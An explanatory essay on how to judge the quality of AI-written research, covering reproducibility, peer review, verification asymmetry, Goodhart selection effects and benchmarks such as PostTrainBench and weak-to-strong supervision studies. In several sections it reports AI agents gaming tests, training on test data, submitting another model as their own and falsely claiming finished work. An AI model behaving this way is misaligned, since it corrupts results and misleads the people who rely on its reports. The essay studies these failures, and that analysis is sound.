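# Judging the quality of AI-generated research

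## What is being judged, and by what means

A machine-written paper is a research paper whose experiments and text an AI system produced, with people at most choosing the topic or selecting among the outputs. Developers have built such systems mainly for machine learning, the branch of computer science that trains programs on data, because an experiment there is itself a program, which the system can write, run and get results from without a laboratory. AI systems also write mathematical proofs, which need no experiments. Science developed its ways of judging research around human authors. Reviewers ordinarily trust that the experiments in a paper took place, since a person who made them up would be risking a career. In *FARS*, an account of a system that writes papers without human help, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumption does not carry over to machine-written work,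 and they ask reviewers to check a paper's claims against the records behind them.

### From a topic to a finished paper

A research agent is an AI system that plans and carries out research steps with tools such as a code environment and web access. A program repeatedly calls a language model, each time passing back the result of the last action. Given a topic, the agent searches the literature and drafts a list of ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a rough experiment. The AI Scientist, the system presented in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), discards any idea that looks too similar to existing papers. The agent turns the surviving idea into a plan, typically an ordered list: install the software, run the existing method for comparison (the baseline), run the new method, decide whether the evidence justifies going on,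 then do finer analyses. It writes code, runs it, reads the error messages, repairs the code and saves the numbers. Some agents start from a working template that people supply, while others write everything from scratch and search through many variants, building on the best. The agent then plots the saved numbers, fills in a blank conference template section by section and looks up references to cite. Another model often reviews the draft.

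Artifacts are the code, logs, raw outputs and plans that an agent leaves behind in addition to the paper. They matter more here than in human research because the same system runs the experiments and reports on them. Tang and colleagues note that an agent can stray from its plan by adding experiments nobody asked for, changing the criterion of success, or declaring success on incomplete results. The finished paper may not show any of this.

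### Four questions inside "quality"

Suppose an AI agent writes a paper about training image-recognition programs by showing them the training images in order from easy to hard. The agent reports that accuracy on a set of test images rose from 76% to 78%. Whether this is a good paper is four questions, and answering one of them helps very little with the others.

Judging a paper includes checking whether the reported work happened as described. The paper might give an average over five training runs when the logs contain only one. A bug may have left the images in random order, so that the trick was never used and the 2 points came from something else. Or the last run may have crashed and the agent filled in a plausible number. The text would be the same in every case, so someone has to find the run behind each figure in the results and read the code to see that it does what the methods section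 describes. This is tedious, but much of it takes more patience than judgment, so a machine can do a fair part of it.

Even if the logs are in order and every number in the paper is correctly reported, the results may not show that the trick raises accuracy. With 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 77% has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points, from chance in which images are in the test set. The difference between two such scores, if they are independent, has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so a gain of 2 points is roughly the size of the noise. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the difference drops to 0.6 points, and chance in the choice of images becomes a poor explanation for the gain. (Both versions are tested on the same images, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.) Training also adds random variation, because a program trained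 twice from different random starting points will usually end up with two different accuracies. The comparison may also be unfair, since the agent could have tuned the settings carefully for the trick and left the baseline on its defaults, or tried twenty versions of the trick and reported the best.

Whether the trick is new depends on what others have already published. A workshop paper from some years back may describe the same sorting under another name, which a specialist will recognize but a keyword search will miss. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also count new insight into existing methods as original. A paper that admitted the trick was old but explained why it works could therefore pass the originality test even if the invented paper fails it.

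Finally, a paper can be honest, sound and new, and still be of no use to anyone. A two-point improvement on a small data set that researchers have stopped using has little value. If the same improvement required no extra compute and held for large models too, many people would adopt the method within months. NeurIPS asks its reviewers whether others are likely to use the ideas or build on them. The answer is a forecast, which nobody can check when it is made. Competent people can disagree longer about whether work matters than about the other three questions, without anyone having made a mistake.

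Conferences divide quality in much the same way. NeurIPS reviewers score quality, clarity, significance and originality, while AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, asks for separate judgments of soundness, significance and novelty. Soundness, which NeurIPS calls "quality", is mostly about whether the conclusion follows. Clarity doesn't match any of the four questions, although an unclear paper makes all of them harder to answer. Neither conference has a separate score for whether the work took place. Tang and colleagues tried to address this with an audit in which reviewers look for eight kinds of failure. Fabricated results, made-up citations, and baselines or methods that never existed bear on whether the work happened. Mathematical errors, internal contradictions and badly designed experiments bear on whether the conclusion follows. "Spurious novelty" bears on whether the work is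 new, and the eighth kind concerns the language. The audit has no item for importance, which the reviewers score separately.

### Doing a study again

One way to test a paper is to redo it, but the terms for this are notoriously inconsistent. Reproduction here means obtaining a study's reported results again from the same data, with the original or rewritten code. Replication means testing the study's claim again on new data. This distinction follows the US National Academies' 2019 definitions. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020) sets out those definitions, in which reproducibility involves the original data and code, and replicability involves new data and similar methods. A robustness check keeps the data and varies the analysis to see whether the result depends on a choice the researchers could just as well have made differently.

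For the invented paper, a reproduction would rerun the agent's code on the same images to check whether the result is again 78%. A robustness check would keep the images but change the random starting points, the size of the program or the rule for deciding which images count as easy. A replication would test whether showing the easy images first also helps with a different collection of images.

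Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the next. If some test images had slipped into the training set, every rerun would still return 78%, but the claim would be no better supported. A reproduction mainly shows whether the reported work happened, and testing the conclusion requires a robustness check or a replication. Reproduction still comes first, because a finding that fails it has little claim to belief. A US National Science Foundation subcommittee called reproducibility "a minimum necessary condition for a finding to be believable and informative" in a 2015 report that *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) discusses.

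Rewriting a study's code falls between reproduction and robustness testing. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a NeurIPS programme, classes reimplementation as robustness. Calling it reproduction is more natural when the person rewriting the code intends exactly the same analysis, with "robustness" kept for deliberate changes. Other communities reverse the meanings of the main terms. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* for ECIR 2026, an information retrieval conference, uses "replicability" for a different team with the same experimental setup and "reproducibility" for a different team with a different setup. Readers who see either word in a study should therefore check what the researchers held fixed.

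### How conference peer review works

Computer scientists publish much of their most prestigious work at annual conferences, whereas other fields use journals. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers describes a typical procedure. Authors upload an anonymized paper of at most nine pages, excluding references and appendices, and may attach code. Reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, bid on the papers they would like to read, and the organizers use the bids when assigning papers. Reviewing is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities. Each reviewer writes an assessment, scores the four criteria from 1 to 4, gives an overall score from 1 to 6 and rates their own confidence from 1 to 5. An area chair, who is responsible for a batch of papers, then tells the authors which points could change the outcome. After the authors reply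 and a discussion takes place, the area chair writes a final summary with a decision, which a senior area chair checks.

On the NeurIPS scale, an overall 3 is a borderline reject and a 4 is a borderline accept. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, used the values 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 in 2026, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. The threshold is a guide, and NeurIPS tells area chairs not to focus too much on scores and to read the comments carefully. A chair may overrule unanimous reviewers if the written justification is as thorough as a full review. In practice decisions stay close to the scores, as NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports for that year. So when researchers report that a machine-written paper scored above the threshold, they mean that its average score was in the range where papers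 are usually accepted. The paper may not have gone through the final decision or been published.

The acceptance rate is the share of submissions that a venue accepts. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. That total includes 5,042 papers that authors withdrew; of the 13,763 that reached a decision, the conference accepted 39%. NeurIPS accepted 24.5% in 2025. Conferences also host workshops, smaller meetings on a single theme, which are much easier to get into. Yamada and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 70% for one workshop at ICLR 2025, against 32% for the main conference. That a paper passed peer review therefore means little unless the reader knows whether a workshop or a main conference accepted it.

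Reviewers also leave parts of a paper unchecked. NeurIPS does not require them to read the supplementary material, which contains the code, or expect reviewers of theoretical papers to verify every line of a proof. A reviewer can claim a confidence of 3 out of 5 without having checked the mathematics carefully. Blind reviewers thus largely trust that the reported work happened. Conferences have begun to check some things that are easy to verify. In 2026 ICLR used software to compare the references in submissions with bibliographic databases, and rejected papers that cited documents that did not exist. The software also flagged genuine references, for instance where authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper.

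### The ways of judging

A verifier is any procedure, human or automatic, that decides whether an output is acceptable, such as a test program or a panel of reviewers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for automatic scorers but not for blind review or grading by people who know that an AI wrote the paper. The seven ways of judging below start with checks that a machine can run and move towards judgments that, until recently, only people gave. The last two attempt to produce such judgments for large numbers of papers.

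| Way of judging | Which of the four questions it can answer |
|---|---|
| Automatic score on a set task | Whether the agent really achieved the measured result; newness and importance only so far as the designers built them into the task |
| Proof software | Whether a mathematical conclusion follows, provided the formal statement matches the intended one |
| Reproduction and replication by independent agents | Whether the reported work happened (reproduction) and whether the claim holds up on new data (replication) |
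| Blind peer review | Whether the conclusion follows, is new and matters, as far as a reader can tell from the paper alone |
| Expert assessment with code and logs open | All four, if the experts have the time to go through the artifacts |
| Automated reviewers | The same questions as blind review, by way of a model's estimate; whether the work happened only if the model also gets the artifacts |
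| Head-to-head ranking | Which of two papers is better overall, with soundness, newness and importance merged into one verdict and no pass mark |

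## Why research cannot be scored like a game

The strongest Go programs learned largely by playing against themselves, without anyone telling them which moves were good. To learn research in the same way, AI systems would need a fixed scoring rule, which is a rule set in advance that gives every finished attempt a score without further judgment. Go has such a rule for the whole game, but research has them only for certain parts. For the rest, people use a proxy, a measurable quantity, such as a reviewer's score, that stands in for the quality they care about.

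### How a Go program learns from its own games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the game ends when both pass. Under Chinese rules, each player counts the points their stones occupy or surround, and White receives 7.5 extra points because Black moved first. If Black has 185 points and White has 176, Black wins by 1.5. Human players may disagree over which stones would have survived, but a program can keep playing until that is clear. The rules cover every position that can arise, and applying them takes almost no effort.

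DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned Go from the results of games against itself, without human examples. Its neural network takes in a position and returns a probability for each possible move, together with a value v between −1 and +1 that predicts who will win. Before each move, the program searches ahead, using the probabilities to pick which continuations to look at and the values to compare the resulting positions. This search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. After the game, the program gives each position a result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. It then adjusts the network to make (z − v)² smaller, which brings the predicted value closer to the result, and to bring the move probabilities closer to the search's choices. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats over millions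 of games.

A single +1 or −1 gives very little information about a game of some 200 moves, and the loser may have played most of them well. Over many games this matters less, because strong moves turn up more often in wins than in losses. Even so, Go programs of superhuman strength have simple weaknesses that an opponent can exploit, as Jan Leike (2022) mentions in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. But when an opponent does so, the game is still correctly scored as a loss, and the program can learn from it.

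### What research lacks

Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* contrasts chess and Go, which are very large but finite, with mathematics, where problems are unlimited in range and variety. Size is probably not the main obstacle, since no program can search all Go positions either. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2025), says an AI system can practise a task only if it can start again, make many attempts and receive a reward for the result. The agent that wrote the invented paper on showing training images in order from easy to hard can restart its experiment as often as its budget allows, but it has no reward for the paper as a whole.

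No event ends a research project the way two passes end a game of Go. The agent could always add another data set, another random starting point or a larger model, and deciding that the evidence is sufficient is itself a judgment about quality. Kirgis and colleagues argue that an agent cannot choose which hypotheses to consider, or decide what evidence would settle them, by hill-climbing, which means improving step by step by following a score. Nor can the agent learn from the score that its whole approach has failed and that it should start over, because the score is defined within that approach.

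Researchers also have no single objective. A paper can do well on one of the four questions and badly on another, and there is no agreed rule for how far importance makes up for a weak test, so each reviewer who gives an overall score uses their own weights. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task "crisp" if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the right answer, and "fuzzy" if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't write down how. The troublesome ones are those on which human judgment is systematically wrong, because adding judges does not remove an error they all share.

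Feedback on importance is also slow. Suppose it takes two years to find out whether other researchers use a method. A system that had to wait that long before each round of improvement would get five rounds in a decade, however many papers it wrote.

Another difficulty is that a reviewer judges a text the agent wrote, and the agent may have learned what reviewers like. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and Bob seems unlikely to have made up such a story. The same story would be weaker evidence if Bob were far more intelligent. Similarly, clear prose and tidy tables used to suggest months of work, but a language model can produce them in minutes whether or not the experiments were any good.

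The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives five conditions that make it easy to train AI on a task: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. Go satisfies the first four, and a program's share of wins over many games supplies the ranking. Human review of whole papers satisfies only the last, because reviewers give graded scores, though these are noisy. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that how easy it is to train AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As evidence, he observes that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. He also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This weakens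 the evidence somewhat, because tasks that are hard to check would rarely appear among the benchmarks.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Even without a fixed scoring rule, people might cope by leaving the writing to agents and spending their time on checking, if checking a paper took much less work than writing it. Computer scientists make this idea precise with NP, a class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. For example, someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 could try the prime numbers in order and would succeed at the 23rd, 83. Checking the certificate "83 and 97" takes one multiplication. Nobody has published a practical way to factor numbers with many hundreds of digits on an ordinary computer, but multiplying the factors together remains easy. Most computer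 scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP have no fast method of solution (the conjecture that P ≠ NP).

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, notes that internet security depends on some problems being much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. He also mentions that students learn to solve differential equations by methods their courses never justify. This does little harm, because anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. For the same reason, Cook argues that an unreliable AI system is acceptable if its answers are much easier to check than to find.

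Wei extends the idea to everyday tasks and finds that the gap between solving and checking varies. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. For some tasks, checking is harder than solving, and Wei counts many scientific hypotheses among these. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

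Leike is more optimistic. He worked at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and he wanted AI to do much of that research itself. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many areas. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could never build, and companies assess employees in a small fraction of the time the employees spend working. His example from research is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take 12 hours in total. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

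Chance could account for much of that figure. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, both accepting 1/16 of the papers and both rejecting 9/16. The actual committees closed about 39% of the gap between that rate and full agreement. Leike says the example supports his claim at least for writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, but he leaves open whether such papers advance knowledge. He also lists exceptions to the claim. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some encrypted data contains a dog is very hard. Material designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest material. And if an evaluator cannot safely run a piece of code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

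Problems in NP have solutions that are easy to check by definition, so they are no evidence that checking is easier than solving for problems outside the class. For instance, it is easy to multiply two large primes, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that a given large number is the product of exactly two primes. A checker can get around this by asking the producer for the primes and rejecting any number that comes without them. Reviewers can do the same with research by refusing papers that arrive without code and logs. This puts the burden on the producer, but it helps only where there is proof that is easy to check, and it will sometimes exclude good work that is hard to document.

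The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks that most practical tasks lack this property. If he picked a random object in his house and researched it in depth, he writes, he would usually find problems he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix problems that buyers don't notice. A reply under the essay, apparently by Wentworth, adds the example of choosing a refrigerator. He could not write down a test for which one best serves his long-term values, and he could not check a supposed proof either, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to recognize a wrong assumption about them. The reply also discusses a biology paper about inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but cannot reliably tell from the paper alone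 whether its main result is correct.

Other commenters object that NP is a class of formal problems, and choosing a refrigerator is too vague to be inside or outside it. They also object that a buyer can benefit from a product without knowing every way to improve it. Both objections seem right, but neither helps much with the biology paper, where the reader is missing facts. In the discussion, Wentworth also narrows his claim to say that one important property that is hard to verify is enough to prevent safe delegation if the outcome depends on it. He does not claim that most important properties are hard to verify. A paper can fail this way too if its test images leaked into the training set, even when the reviewer has confirmed everything else.

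Leike and Wentworth are partly answering different questions. Leike compares the effort of evaluating research with the effort of producing it, while Wentworth asks whether the evaluator can end up justifiably confident. A twelve-hour review can take far less work than writing the paper and still be too short to find out whether the paper is true.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a precise metric improved. In what he calls normal science, they also ask whether the experiment was informative, whether the explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. These questions are less precise, but experiments keep producing new data, and in mathematics people can check each step by established methods. Carlsmith thinks people have judged this kind of research fairly well. In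 conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, evaluators have neither new data nor established methods for checking each step, so they can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

The invented paper could contain all three. It could report that accuracy rose to 78%, which is a claim about a number. It could offer the hypothesis that the order works because easy images give the program a better starting point, which further experiments could test. It could also close by arguing that all learning, human or artificial, should proceed from easy to hard, which would be largely conceptual unless the argument made predictions.

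A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The reader had looked up how quickly nerve cells reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found very different published figures. Working out which figure measures the intended thing takes more than rechecking the data. The objection is fair as a description of science, but Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how others can evaluate it, whatever thinking went into it. He excludes Einstein's theory of relativity, though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions.

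### What a checker can confirm or refute

The NP argument was about certificates for a "yes". Research often offers only certificates for a "no".

| Question about a paper | What could quickly settle a yes | What could quickly settle a no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the work happen as described? | Complete logs and code, provided the logs are genuine | A reported number with no run behind it |
| Does the conclusion follow? | In mathematics, a fully checked proof; for experiments, usually nothing | One serious flaw, such as test images in the training set |
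| Is it new? | Nothing, since someone may have missed an earlier paper | One earlier paper with the same result |
| Does it matter? | Nothing at the time of review | Rarely anything, unless the result concerns something nobody uses any more |

The formal argument applies well to mathematical conclusions and fairly well to whether the work happened. A lucky or well-read checker can refute a paper's experimental conclusions or its claim to be new in minutes, but even an excellent checker cannot confirm them as fast. The argument gives almost no help in judging importance.

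Leike's evidence from NeurIPS concerns a single verdict that combines soundness, newness and importance. It shows that reviewers recognize something in common, which might be quality or shared taste. It does not show whether the work happened, since reviewers mostly take that on trust. Wentworth's biology paper raises doubts about both the work and the conclusion. His refrigerator example is closer to importance, where even the person who will benefit may not know what to look for. Carlsmith's distinction mainly concerns whether a conclusion follows, but it also applies to importance, because a reviewer's forecast of whether others will use a paper is conceptual in his sense.

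### Picking the best of 100 papers

When people cannot measure quality directly, they select work using a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. Leike gives citation counts and numbers of published papers as examples from research. Part of the effect comes from people gaming the measure, but some of it occurs even if everyone is honest.

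Suppose that an agent writes 100 papers and a reviewer scores them all. Each score is the paper's true quality plus an error:

score = quality + error

Suppose quality and error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of papers then have a quality between −1 and 1. The developer picks the paper with the highest score.

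The variances of independent quantities add, so scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the top score averages about 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. Quality and error have the same spread and count equally towards the score, so each contributes half of this on average. The selected paper therefore has an expected quality of about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is luck. The paper with the highest quality has an expected quality of 2.51, but it may well rank below the top because of an unlucky score.

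A paper picked at random would have an expected quality of 0, so even the noisy reviewer provides about 71% of the improvement that perfect judgment would give. But anyone who takes the winning score at face value overestimates the paper's quality by a factor of two. With 10,000 papers instead of 100, the top score rises to about 5.45 and the expected quality of the selected paper to 2.72, while the best paper has a quality of about 3.85. Producing more papers improves the selected paper but also widens the gap between its score and its expected quality, from 1.77 to 2.72.

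With an error-free rule, the score equals the quality, and the selected paper is the best one no matter how many there are. The count at the end of a Go game is error-free about who won that game. (It is a noisy guide to who is the stronger player, which is why players need many games to find out.)

### Training the generator against the judge

In the example, the reviewer's errors were unrelated to anything the agent did. That changes if developers train the agent on the reviewer's scores, because training strengthens whatever raised the score, whether quality or error. Suppose the agent learns habits that add 3 points to every score and nothing to quality, such as confident phrasing or leaving out failed runs. The best-scored of 100 papers now gets about 6.55, but its expected quality is still 1.77. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell this from a real improvement of 3 points. If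 the same habits also lower average quality by 1 point, perhaps because the agent stops running checks that could expose a weak result, the top score is about 5.55, still 2 points higher than before training, while the paper's expected quality drops to 0.77.

The amounts are made up, and real training would probably improve quality as well, at least at first. Leike expects any proxy for research quality to fail if developers optimize it too hard, but thinks some will be useful for a while before people need better ones. Go doesn't have this problem, because a program can raise its score only by winning.

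Bowkis and colleagues argue that an agent rewarded for research that people approve of learns to avoid the mistakes they notice. The remaining mistakes are likely to be mostly ones that reviewers miss, so a human check finds fewer errors even if the number that matter has not fallen. The researchers also expect agents to make some mistakes that no person would, which reviewers have little practice in spotting. For example, an agent testing a model for deceptive behaviour might give the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

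Current models sometimes try to pass the check without doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The rates for ordinary research are presumably lower, because these tasks had no honest solution. But research agents also face questions with no good answer, and a reviewer cannot always tell which ones those are.

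### How science manages with noisy judges

Some parts of research do have hard checks. Wei says people can often make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or thorough tests for a program. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of side 1, meets all five of his conditions. Benchmark scores provide a similar check for experimental work, and proof software does so for theorems. For the invented paper, test images that the agent has never had access to would give a trustworthy measurement of accuracy. But people still have to decide whether accuracy on those images is worth measuring. In Go, winning is the whole aim, whereas in research somebody has to choose a metric to represent the aim, and that choice may be a poor one.

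The other reply is that human science has progressed even though its judges have always been unreliable. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, an invisible substance that supposedly carried light waves. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it although evidence was lacking. Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Scientists had misjudged the idea for decades, but they kept building on it and testing it until they found the error. This process works well in physics, where hypotheses are comparatively easy to test, and less well in psychology.

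Errors usually come to light because somebody needs the result to be true. If the easy-to-hard order does nothing, other laboratories that adopt it will see no gain and most will drop it, whether or not anyone publishes a correction. A false paper that nobody uses can stay in the literature indefinitely. Even when people use a result and something fails, they may not be able to tell where the error is. The reply under Wentworth's essay describes a product that works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. When it fails, finding out who made the mistake may be a large project, and the same is true of a method that rests on many earlier papers.

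This kind of correction takes time. Eighteen years passed between the Michelson–Morley experiment and special relativity, and even when an attempt to reproduce a machine-learning result fails quickly, the failure can take months to become widely known. The software researcher Martin Monperrus describes AI systems that write a full paper in minutes, after which reviewers spend hours on each paper. If new papers build on unchecked ones at that speed, an error can spread widely before anyone relies on it enough to notice. Bowkis and colleagues are especially worried about research on the safety of advanced AI, where the first sign of a mistake could be a dangerous system already in use.

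Correction also requires users and judges whose mistakes are independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that support the same conclusion and rely on the same unrecognized assumption. A reader who treats them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be far too confident. The risk is greater when the same model writes and checks the papers, or when the models that do so have similar training. In the selection example, averaging the scores of four reviewers with independent errors raises the expected quality of the chosen paper from 1.77 to about 2.24, but it stays at 1.77 if the reviewers are copies of one model and make identical errors.

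## Research tasks with an automatic score

AI developers have built research tasks that a program can score. They choose a question, give a research agent a computer and a budget, and have the program score whatever the agent submits. Each task therefore has something close to the fixed scoring rule of Go. All the cases Kirgis and colleagues list of agents beating human experts come from tasks of this kind.

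### How PostTrainBench works

A scored task needs starting material, a metric, a budget and a test that the agent cannot simply copy. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) built one around post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. The agent receives one of four small raw models and one of seven benchmarks, which range from school arithmetic to health advice. It has internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a processor that companies use to train AI. It gets no starting code or training data, so it has to find the data and write the training program itself.

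At the end, the agent submits the trained model, and a separate program scores it on the benchmark's test questions. These questions are public, so only the rules keep the agent from training on them. The rules also forbid altering the scoring program or submitting a different model. A language model then reads the agent's code and data, and if it finds cheating, the run gets the score of the untrained model.

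There are 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Rank and colleagues average over the four models and then weight each benchmark:

weight = 1 / (official score − untrained score)

The official score is the score of the assistants that the models' makers built from the same raw models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, these assistants average 29.2% and the raw models 1.7%, a gap of 27.5 points. On BFCL, which tests whether a model can call a software function correctly, the gap is 83.5 points. Because the gap is smaller on AIME, a point gained there counts about three times as much as a point on BFCL.

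In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official ones. Running all 28 combinations once costs up to about $840 in processor time, plus $600–750 in Opus 4.6 usage fees.

Tripling the score may not take much post-training, because the untrained models reach 18.1% if the prompt includes a few worked examples. They often fail because they answer in the wrong format. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%, they average 8.5%. Rank and colleagues therefore expect raising the score from 7.5% to about 30% to be relatively easy, and raising it further to be much harder. Agents beat the official versions in a few narrow cases. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's version, but Google was building a general assistant and the agent only had to do well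 on one benchmark.

The score also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own agent program and 7.7% in an open-source one. The March figures describe earlier agents. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several later systems have raised scores by adding structure to the agent's working loop, and *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 28 combinations.

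Agents cheated often enough to matter. An audit of the more recently tested agents flagged 23 instances of training on test material. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs, and in one case it had copied test problems and changed the function names. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, gave up on training and submitted the official model as its own. The audit relies on a language model, which may miss some cheating and flag runs that had none.

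Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, the agent changes one component of an existing system and has to show that the improvement carries over to other settings and larger scales. In May 2026, they found that agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods and were better at tuning than at inventing methods.

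### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known claim that agents have outperformed human researchers concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The problem is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A student that copies all its teacher's mistakes ends up no better than the teacher, but a strong model may already know enough to disregard some of them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, mainly used a task in which a model sees two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. Their metric is the performance gap recovered:

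PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, each from a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and shared their findings and code. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

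The two efforts were unequal. Even at twelve hours a day, the two people would have put in 168 hours, and they were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The result shows that agents can far surpass a modest baseline on this metric, but it is weaker evidence of what a human team could have achieved with the same freedom and a similar amount of work.

The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers had removed the correct labels from the agents' computers, but agents could still infer some of them from the scores. For the five examples they were least sure about, agents changed one answer at a time and resubmitted to see whether the score went up. They also trained from many random starting points, kept the result that happened to score highest and used it to train the next model. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that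 this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods, so the winner's score is likely to be too high. Limiting submissions suppressed these tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Other tricks avoided the research problem altogether. On a mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, where the model was supposed to judge whether a program was correct, agents ran the program instead. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of its own work, reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

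Testing the winning methods on other tasks gives better evidence. The researchers applied the top two to mathematics and coding, where they could retune the settings but not change the methods. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. So at least one method was not specific to chat. But a new test set can miss methods that exploit shortcuts in the data. On mathematics and coding, such methods also did well on test questions from a different source, because the shortcuts existed there too.

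The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method in its summary, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect they set it up poorly, since they tried only a simple way of getting the model's own preferences, but it is hard to tell from one attempt. Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation.

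### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

In August 2026 a second team at Anthropic tried to make the score harder to game. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents trained small open models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise), obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a proxy instead of doing what the user wants) and concealing uncertainty.

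For each failure, the agents try to improve results on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes. The total score is the geometric mean of these shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so an agent gains nothing by doing very well on one benchmark if it makes no progress on another. A method that closes 90%, 60% and 0% of the gap has an ordinary average of 50% but a total score of 0, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%.

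Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They wrote down every method before seeing its results, and another copy of the model checked the code for forbidden data. Training took about 30 minutes per method. The agents never saw the test questions and did not know which additional benchmark the researchers had held back.

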